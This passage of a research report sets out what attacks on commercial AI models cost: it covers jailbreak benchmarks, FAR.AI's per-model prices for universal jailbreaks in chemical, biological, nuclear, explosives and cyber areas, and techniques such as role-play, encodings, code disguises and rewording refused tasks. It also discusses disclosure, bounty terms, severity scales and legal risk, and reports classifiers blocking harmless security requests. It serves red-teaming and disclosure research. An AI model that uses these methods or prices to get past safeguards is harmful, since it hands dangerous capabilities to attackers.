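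*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), from Washington State University, altered images slightly so that a model would describe a different scene. The attack used 121 queries per image to find which regions most affected the target model's description, then computed the changes on surrogate models. The queries cost about $0.15 per image on GPT-5 and $0.21 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Out of 100 images, the attack succeeded on 97 with GPT-5, 85 with Gemini and 70 with Claude, so each success cost between $0.16 and $0.30. The attack makes a model misdescribe an image but does not get past a refusal, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a jailbreak.

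The table compares these figures with those from earlier experiments. Some entries are a reported total divided by the number of successes. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack | Cost of one success | Cost of the whole project | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text from ChatGPT (Nasr and colleagues) | $0.02 per passage | $200 | Building and searching the comparison data |
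| *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Ahmed and colleagues) | $2.44 and $119.97 | — | Jailbreak attempts and early experiments |
| Width of five OpenAI models (Carlini and colleagues) | $1 to $800 per model | $1,005 | Tests on open models, wages |
| Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples (Qi and colleagues) | Under $0.20 per model | — | Testing the result, wages |
| Retraining GPT-4 (Zhan and colleagues) | Under $245 per model | Under $245 (estimate) | Researchers' own time |
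| Jailbreak-tuning (Murphy and colleagues) | About $50 per training job | — | Testing the result, wages |
| AUTORISE (Gautam and colleagues) | $0.07 and $0.29 per jailbreak | $115.85 for two runs | Comparison runs, wages |
| Altered images (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | $0.16 to $0.30 per image | $57 for 100 images on each of three models | GPU time, wages |
| Agent challenge (Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute) | Under $2.80 in prizes | $171,800 in prizes | Model queries, organizers' time |

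### Why published prices mislead

A published price usually covers only the final version of an attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used about 15 GPU-hours to attack 100 images with a version of their attack that uses an open model instead of querying the target. Comparing nine variants of that version took 132 GPU-hours. Building the images this way incurs no API charges, but at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour it would cost about $0.30 per image, which is more than the avoided queries would cost.

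Others often cover part of an attack's cost. The Center for AI Safety supplied the computing power for the GCG suffix search. In the agent challenge, players made about 900 attempts each on average, and the prize money averaged about $86 per player. A research group that hired people to do the same work would pay far more.

Attacks counted as successes also differ greatly in value. A 29-cent AUTORISE jailbreak is a prompt that worked at least once, and most such prompts failed when the team sent them to GPT-5.4 again. Gautam and colleagues argue that their method is about a hundred times cheaper than earlier ones because an attacker pays only once to find the prompts and can then try them on another model for $1 to $3. That saving lasts only until developers train their models to refuse those prompts.

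### Comparing attacks with equal numbers of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares attack methods more fairly by giving each one the same number of calls to the target model. The researchers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Chinese universities, chose this measure because every black-box attack has to call the target, and outsiders can count those calls but not the computation inside a closed model. Providers also limit how fast customers can send queries and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones, so an attacker's calls are limited.

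A method's score, ASR@B (attack success rate), is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls to the target model. Refusals, blocked answers and exploratory calls all count toward B, and attempts on a request stop at the first success. Calls to the attacking model are counted separately.

The team re-tested 11 methods this way on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries random changes to the request. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%, so studies with different call limits can rank the two methods differently.

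The attacks' rankings also depended on the target. The table's three right-hand columns come from a second experiment with 20 calls, 100 requests from another benchmark and a different judge, so percentages are comparable only within a column. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task in eight fixed templates and uses at most eight calls. ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request before hiding it in such a task. ReCode, He and colleagues' own method, combines parts of the others.

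| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 calls | GPT-4o, 100 calls | GPT-5, 20 calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 calls | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 89.0% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | — | — | 85% | 80% | 46% |

TAP ranked last among the four older methods on Llama but first on GPT-5 and Claude. A version of ReCode without the programming disguise did better than full ReCode on Claude, reaching 57%.

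ReCode called GPT-5 an average of 7.2 times per request, counting each failure as 20 calls. At $0.024 per call, each success would cost about $0.20 before overheads. ReCode made the same number of calls to its attacking model, whereas ReNeLLM made 26 and TAP 45. ReNeLLM had seemed to need very few calls in the first experiment, where it averaged 3.9 to the target, because it does much of its work before it contacts the target.

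Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can still differ in tokens, price and the labor of writing templates, which He and colleagues acknowledge their measure ignores. The measure doesn't count the work of writing CodeAttack's eight templates, which helps to explain why handwritten attacks do so well. Every method that needed an attacking model used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. This removes one source of unfairness but may understate how well methods that benefit from a stronger attacker perform.

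### The price of a reliable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a universal jailbreak costs on the main closed models. The team at FAR.AI collected 67 known techniques, such as role-play, false authority and text encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

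The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. The team called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

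For the dollar estimate, the team imagined an attacker who tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 103. That is roughly the sample needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad one and an 80% chance of accepting a good one. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

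c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the price of one attempt, s the average chance of passing the screen, V the number of combinations in the pool and W the number expected to pass both tests. R is a correction that raises the price when the successful combinations are close copies of one another.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 10% of combinations pass the screen and 2% pass both tests. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per combination and works through 50 combinations, so the attack takes 875 attempts and costs $17.50. If near-copies double the search, the cost rises to $35. Skipping the screen would raise that $35 to about $206, because every combination would need all 103 attempts.

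The table gives the team's estimates for July 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

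The report's headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are simpler averages. They divide the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found in any area, which was 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Total spending therefore works out to about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

The $14,200 figure appears wherever the search found no successful attack. It relies on the statistical rule that if n tries all fail, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The figure is a lower limit on the cost for someone who uses the same pool of techniques and the same random search, and a different attack could cost less. Because the limit is identical for all four models, it doesn't indicate whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

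The biology results need particular caution because the automated evaluators missed 33% of the biology jailbreaks that people had identified, compared with 24% overall. They rarely counted a failure as a success. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate probably varies between jailbreaks, since the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, some jailbreaks that should have passed on Grok 4.5 or Gemini may have gone uncounted.

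The models' ranking by attack price is more certain than the prices themselves. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen from one request to 30, Gemini's median price ranged from $285 to $979, but Gemini always cost more to attack than Grok and less than the other two. They also note that the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They did not test attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as PAIR and TAP, or check whether the answers were correct.

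### When skilled time is the main cost

Of the 500 combinations the experienced attacker chose, 77% were universal in at least one area on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Expertise can therefore replace most of the queries, but the published prices don't include the expert's time.

On better-defended models, that time may be the largest expense. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) said his team at the UK AI Security Institute took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, using a publicly known attack, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this roughly 40-fold increase was for biological misuse.

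The differences within a single model can be almost as large. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He attributed the gains in resistance mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training, because in the data he showed, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. A buyer therefore can't judge how long an attack would take from how capable the model is.

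At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, ten minutes of work costs $17 and seven hours costs $700. A newcomer would pay more, because the institute's testers had two years of experience and a stock of earlier attacks. Davies called time a rough measure, but his team had by then broken every model it had tried. The institute reportedly needed six hours to break GPT-5.5. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was universal on that model.

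Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a much longer search, about 1,700 hours of testing against its newer classifiers, found no universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, the 3/n rule would put the average time to find one above 560 hours, or $56,000 at the same wage. But an hour of a novice's work is not equivalent to an hour from one of the institute's specialists, so this figure can't be compared directly with the institute's six or seven hours.

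### What a small group can still afford

A university group with a few thousand dollars can still afford most of the attacks in this report on at least some commercial models. Jailbreaks for individual requests cost cents in API fees on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Universal jailbreaks for chemical, radiological, explosives and cyber requests cost a few hundred dollars on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the group would also have to build the software. A skilled person may need only minutes to jailbreak a model for harms outside the most protected areas, even if the model has strong biological safeguards. The group could also afford book extraction and image attacks where the target is still available.

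Universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to budget for. A random search could cost several times the group's budget and find nothing. Someone with the right experience might succeed in a few hours, but the group can't know that in advance, and its members may need months to gain that experience. Testing a narrower claim, such as whether one technique gets past one safeguard, would be a safer project because it takes a fixed number of queries and gives a usable result even if the attack fails.

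## Whom researchers tell, what they publish and when

A university group that finds a working attack on a closed model has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much of the attack to publish. Many groups have adopted coordinated disclosure from software security, where researchers and companies settled on it after long disputes.

Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, the finder can go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken in reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories.

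This procedure assumes that the company can repair the flaw. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests, which the model learned from examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that better data can sharpen this boundary but never make it perfect. Similarly, Google says it doesn't run a disclosure program for jailbreaks because fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a developer has seen a few examples.

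Past fixes partly support both sides. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected, but the best ones worked again after small changes in wording. A company that reports a jailbreak as fixed may therefore have blocked only one version of it.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The attack may be a single sentence that anyone can copy and use within minutes of publication, whereas turning a published description of a software flaw into a working attack often takes skill and time.

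### Choices researchers have made

On July 11, 2023, Nasr and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT could output training text, and they told OpenAI on August 30. They may have spent part of those seven weeks confirming that the output was training text. They then waited 90 days, a standard period in software security, before publishing. They also informed the developers of the open models they had studied.

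Nasr and colleagues considered publication safe by then. The delay did little to keep the repeated-word trick secret, because other people had found it before OpenAI received the team's report. But the delay did keep people from learning that the output was training data.

Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their suffix attack before publishing it, and also released the code. The companies could block the suffixes in the paper, but anyone with the code and enough computing power could generate new ones. The code also made it easier for other researchers to test how well the suffixes transferred to closed models.

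Bisconti and colleagues did not publish the harmful poems they used to study verse as a jailbreak. Other researchers can still test the general claim with their own verse, but they cannot check the success rate of the handwritten poems. Withholding the poems also gives limited protection, because writing requests as verse is easy to copy.

### Arguments for full, partial and delayed publication

Full publication lets other researchers repeat an experiment with the same prompts and check whether the judge scored the answers correctly. It also warns people who use the models. Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn developers not to train models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards.

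The main objection to publishing jailbreak prompts is that attackers get them too. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, fixing the model later doesn't help with someone who already has those instructions. The HackAPrompt organizers argued that effective jailbreaks were already easy to find, but that argument doesn't apply to a new jailbreak for a well-protected model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave favor partial publication. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Readers would then have to trust the researchers' claims about how dangerous the answers were, and Souly and colleagues found that an alarming excerpt can come from a useless answer. Independent experts could reduce this problem by reviewing the full material in private.

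Delaying publication gives the developer time to respond, but someone else may discover the attack in the meantime. The developer may also fail to fix it, as happened with some of the systems in Ahmed and colleagues' book experiments. A fixed deadline at least prevents a company from postponing publication indefinitely by saying it needs more time.

What researchers should publish, and when, depends on what the attack produces. Researchers who recover a model's width or passages from a well-known novel can usually publish their method after a delay without creating much danger. The case for withholding the prompt is much stronger for a universal jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, even though withholding it makes the result harder to check.

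### Reward programs and their confidentiality terms

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, but jailbreaks often don't qualify. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found an acceptance rate of 27% for jailbreaks, compared with 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs. Only 16% of the vendors, mostly model providers, specified which AI problems they would consider. Another 44% did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them.

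Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined the largest developers in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of the developers they examined.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run reward programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even a resolved jailbreak outside the program without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. An academic who signs could therefore lose the right to publish the result. The terms also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose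 model has the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. Google's users can give an answer a thumbs-down or fill in a legal complaint form, but neither lets them explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

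Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. Their example doesn't establish this motive, since an understaffed safety team might also fail to answer an email. Their case against permanent confidentiality is stronger. They accept that a company needs time to fix a dangerous jailbreak, but want confidentiality agreements to let researchers tell governments and other affected companies, and eventually publish a general account.

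Anthropic has tried a more open approach with a program it runs on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies whose models are affected.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure, because the company opened the cyber program after the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. But cyber and biological jailbreaks also carry different risks. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the software's owner can repair it, but no comparable repair is possible once someone has instructions for a biological weapon.

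### Sending one report to several companies

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems. The form collects information that security teams commonly use to reproduce and prioritize a flaw. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that each report also state how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts.

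Without a measured success rate for a jailbreak, a developer could miss a real flaw. If the jailbreak works on 6% of tries, a developer who tries it ten times has a 54% chance (0.94^10) of seeing no successes and might wrongly dismiss the report. With the rate, the developer knows roughly how many tries to make, and both sides can check whether a later fix worked.

The researchers also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle flaws that affect several companies. In an article for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Myers reported that the researchers were discussing a pilot with partners and planned to build a prototype website for reports.

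Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (July 2026). This open-source system can send one report to several organizations. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), reviewed 12 existing reporting systems. It found that researchers often don't know what to report or where, and that organizations that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them.

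FLARE-AI can pass reports to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review each report and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw. At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

The largest developers also share information privately, under an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which announced it in March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

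They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited delay, the researcher could publish, receive credit and collect a reward paid for by the companies. The clearinghouse would need strong security because it would hold many unfixed jailbreaks in one place.

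### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, a private jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model with export controls for the first time. A team of Amazon researchers, not a university group, had found the jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It also gave a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Techzine, researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, which the model refused. When they then asked it to fix the code, it did, and after a few more steps it wrote test scripts. In one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

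Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon contacted Trump administration officials on Thursday night. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

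The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality right away, so it shut down both models for everyone that night.

The administration said the jailbreak report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source thought the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

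Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

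Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that no jailbreak had occurred. She joined more than a hundred security experts in asking the government to lift the order. She also argued that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers, because it did not cover open-weight models or Chinese alternatives.

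Whether this was a jailbreak depends partly on how broadly one defines the term. Fable 5 performed tasks under one wording that it had refused under another, so the researchers got around a safeguard. But Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the technique got only requests of this kind past them. The tests on weaker models are good evidence that the reported answers added little danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself, and weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked.

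The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

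While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a permanent government process for handling reported jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorize public disclosure. The process could prevent another rushed decision, but it might give officials more control over academic publication than a clearinghouse with a fixed deadline would.

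### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four parts:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
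- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

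A jailbreak can become less serious over time because capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had helped someone find the flaw before other tools could, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner can detect it.

CNAS had proposed four measures of its own a few days earlier. Universality measures how widely a jailbreak works, from one prompt to many across several subjects. Depth measures whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks measures how dangerous the answers are, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

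Suppose a university group finds a prompt that makes a well-protected model identify security flaws in websites. The prompt works on the first try for five types of flaw, but only in a single exchange. Free scanners and weaker models can find all the same flaws. The group has told only the developer. The table shows how this invented finding might score.

| What reviewers assess | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
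|---|---|---|
| Added danger | Capability gain: zero | Unlocks: low |
| Range of uses | Breadth: medium | Universality: medium, many prompts in one subject |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization: high | No separate measure |
| Length of task | No separate measure | Depth: low |
| Availability to attackers | Discoverability: zero | Diffusion: low |

The finding would rate CJS-0 under Anthropic's draft because it scores zero for capability gain. CNAS has no formula for combining its measures, but low scores on three of the four would probably justify only a limited response, such as fixing the jailbreak.

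If the prompt also revealed ten flaws that no other tool could find, the capability gain would be above zero and all four of Anthropic's scores would count. Publishing the prompt would then raise the discoverability score from zero to the maximum. It would also raise the CNAS score for diffusion more than publishing a general description would. Researchers can therefore make a finding more severe by publishing it in full.

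Neither scale has a separate score for how many companies a jailbreak affects. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws, uses an older formula that does:

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F).

V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of test subjects to which the attacker can adapt the jailbreak, and F the average fidelity of the answers. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't measure whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, so a widespread but fairly harmless jailbreak could score highly.

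### The industry framework of November 2026

The Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company had helped write the framework.

Reviewers score capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three each. The first two measure severity and the other two likelihood. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would without safeguards. A three for scope means the same technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding software flaws and writing malware.

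The invented website finding would again get a zero for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful and that developers should handle it through their usual procedures. It was accepting comments on the framework until December 21 and advised against relying on the ratings before then.

The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks. Researchers who report a biological or chemical jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic still have to accept a severity rating based on criteria they can't see, if the programs have not changed since Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August.

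## Usage terms, account bans and legal risk

Developing an attack usually breaks the terms researchers accepted when they opened their account, so they run a risk before they have anything to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from reverse engineering the models, extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits (caps on how many requests an account can send in a given time) and bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's June 2025 contract for business customers had the same ban on bypassing safeguards.

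Read literally, that ban covers every jailbreak study. The ban on reverse engineering could cover measuring a model's width, which Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's permission. The ban on automated extraction could cover recovering training text.

As of June 2026, Anthropic's rules on cyberattacks exempt security research on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test, as well as work within a bug bounty or disclosure program. Anthropic owns Claude, so the exemption would cover an attack on Claude only if Anthropic had agreed to it.

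*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. The terms varied substantially in strictness and specificity, and created particular complications for security research. A group that tries one attack on all five companies' models has to work out five sets of rules.

### Documented bans and feared lawsuits

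A company can respond to a breach of its usage terms by closing the account or by suing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what led to them.

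The best-documented case involves Midjourney, an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had reported that it produced images resembling copyrighted work. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes another case, in which researchers excluded Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, from their main jailbreak experiments, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. They reported no such trouble with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard. Longpre and colleagues also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

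A ban can disrupt more than one of a researcher's projects, because the same account may support unrelated work. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of losing access leads some researchers to study milder attacks or to share results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether, so it can't show how common the problem is.

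There is much less evidence of lawsuits. Midjourney added a threat of legal action to its terms after Southen's first report, but the Copyright Office found no sign that the company had pursued him under the anti-circumvention law. Advocates of legal protection gave the Office no example of a company threatening an AI researcher under that law. They pointed instead to OpenAI's allegation that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so the allegation is weak evidence of how the company would treat a university group.

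### The two US laws

Researchers worry mainly about two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Both laws also carry criminal penalties in some cases.

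In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring computer fraud charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It may also leave out research on bias or false answers, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

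### What the Copyright Office refused and clarified

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201's ban on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during the next three years, according to the Federal Register (2024).

Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and a group of academics asked the Office to extend the exemption to research into other harmful outputs, as did the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such research. An app developers' association and groups representing copyright owners and DVD copy protection opposed the request, partly because they considered it too broad.

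The Register recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she objected that section 1201 was not the obstacle, because companies control access to their own services and could still ban a researcher who had an exemption. She also doubted that the researchers' usual methods counted as circumvention.

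| What researchers do | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Open a new account after a ban | They log in with valid credentials and do not break the login system |
| Get around rate limits | Waiting between requests keeps within the limit, and changing internet addresses does not appear to defeat an effective access control |
| Write jailbreak prompts | The service processes them like other prompts, and safeguards do not work like a password that unlocks a copyrighted work |
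| Fine-tune a model until it stops refusing | Safety training is unlikely to be an access control, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken it too |

The Office thought the suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed were the jailbreaks most like traditional circumvention, because they consist of seemingly random text. But it thought they might not bypass safety training any more than a cleverly worded request does. A researcher who broke into the login system could still violate section 1201.

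The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, supported the exemption. It agreed with the Office about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about jailbreaks, which many researchers use. It argued that a jailbreak could be circumvention if it made a model reveal its hidden system prompt.

Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, co-wrote an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that welcomes the reasoning and says the Office clarified that common techniques alone do not violate section 1201. This slightly overstates the Office's conclusion, which was that a violation was unlikely on a limited record, and a court could decide differently. The reasoning also gives no protection against a computer fraud claim or a lawsuit for breach of contract, and the Office stressed that it was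 not approving the conduct. Still, a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite a detailed government opinion.

### The survey of seven developers and its two proposals

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers in early 2024. The table shows what protection each offered and how openly it enforced its rules.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Describes how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking a request | Allows appeals |
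|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows adversarial tests that researchers report, but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |

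Anthropic and Meta reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow all the published rules and still not know whether the protection applied.

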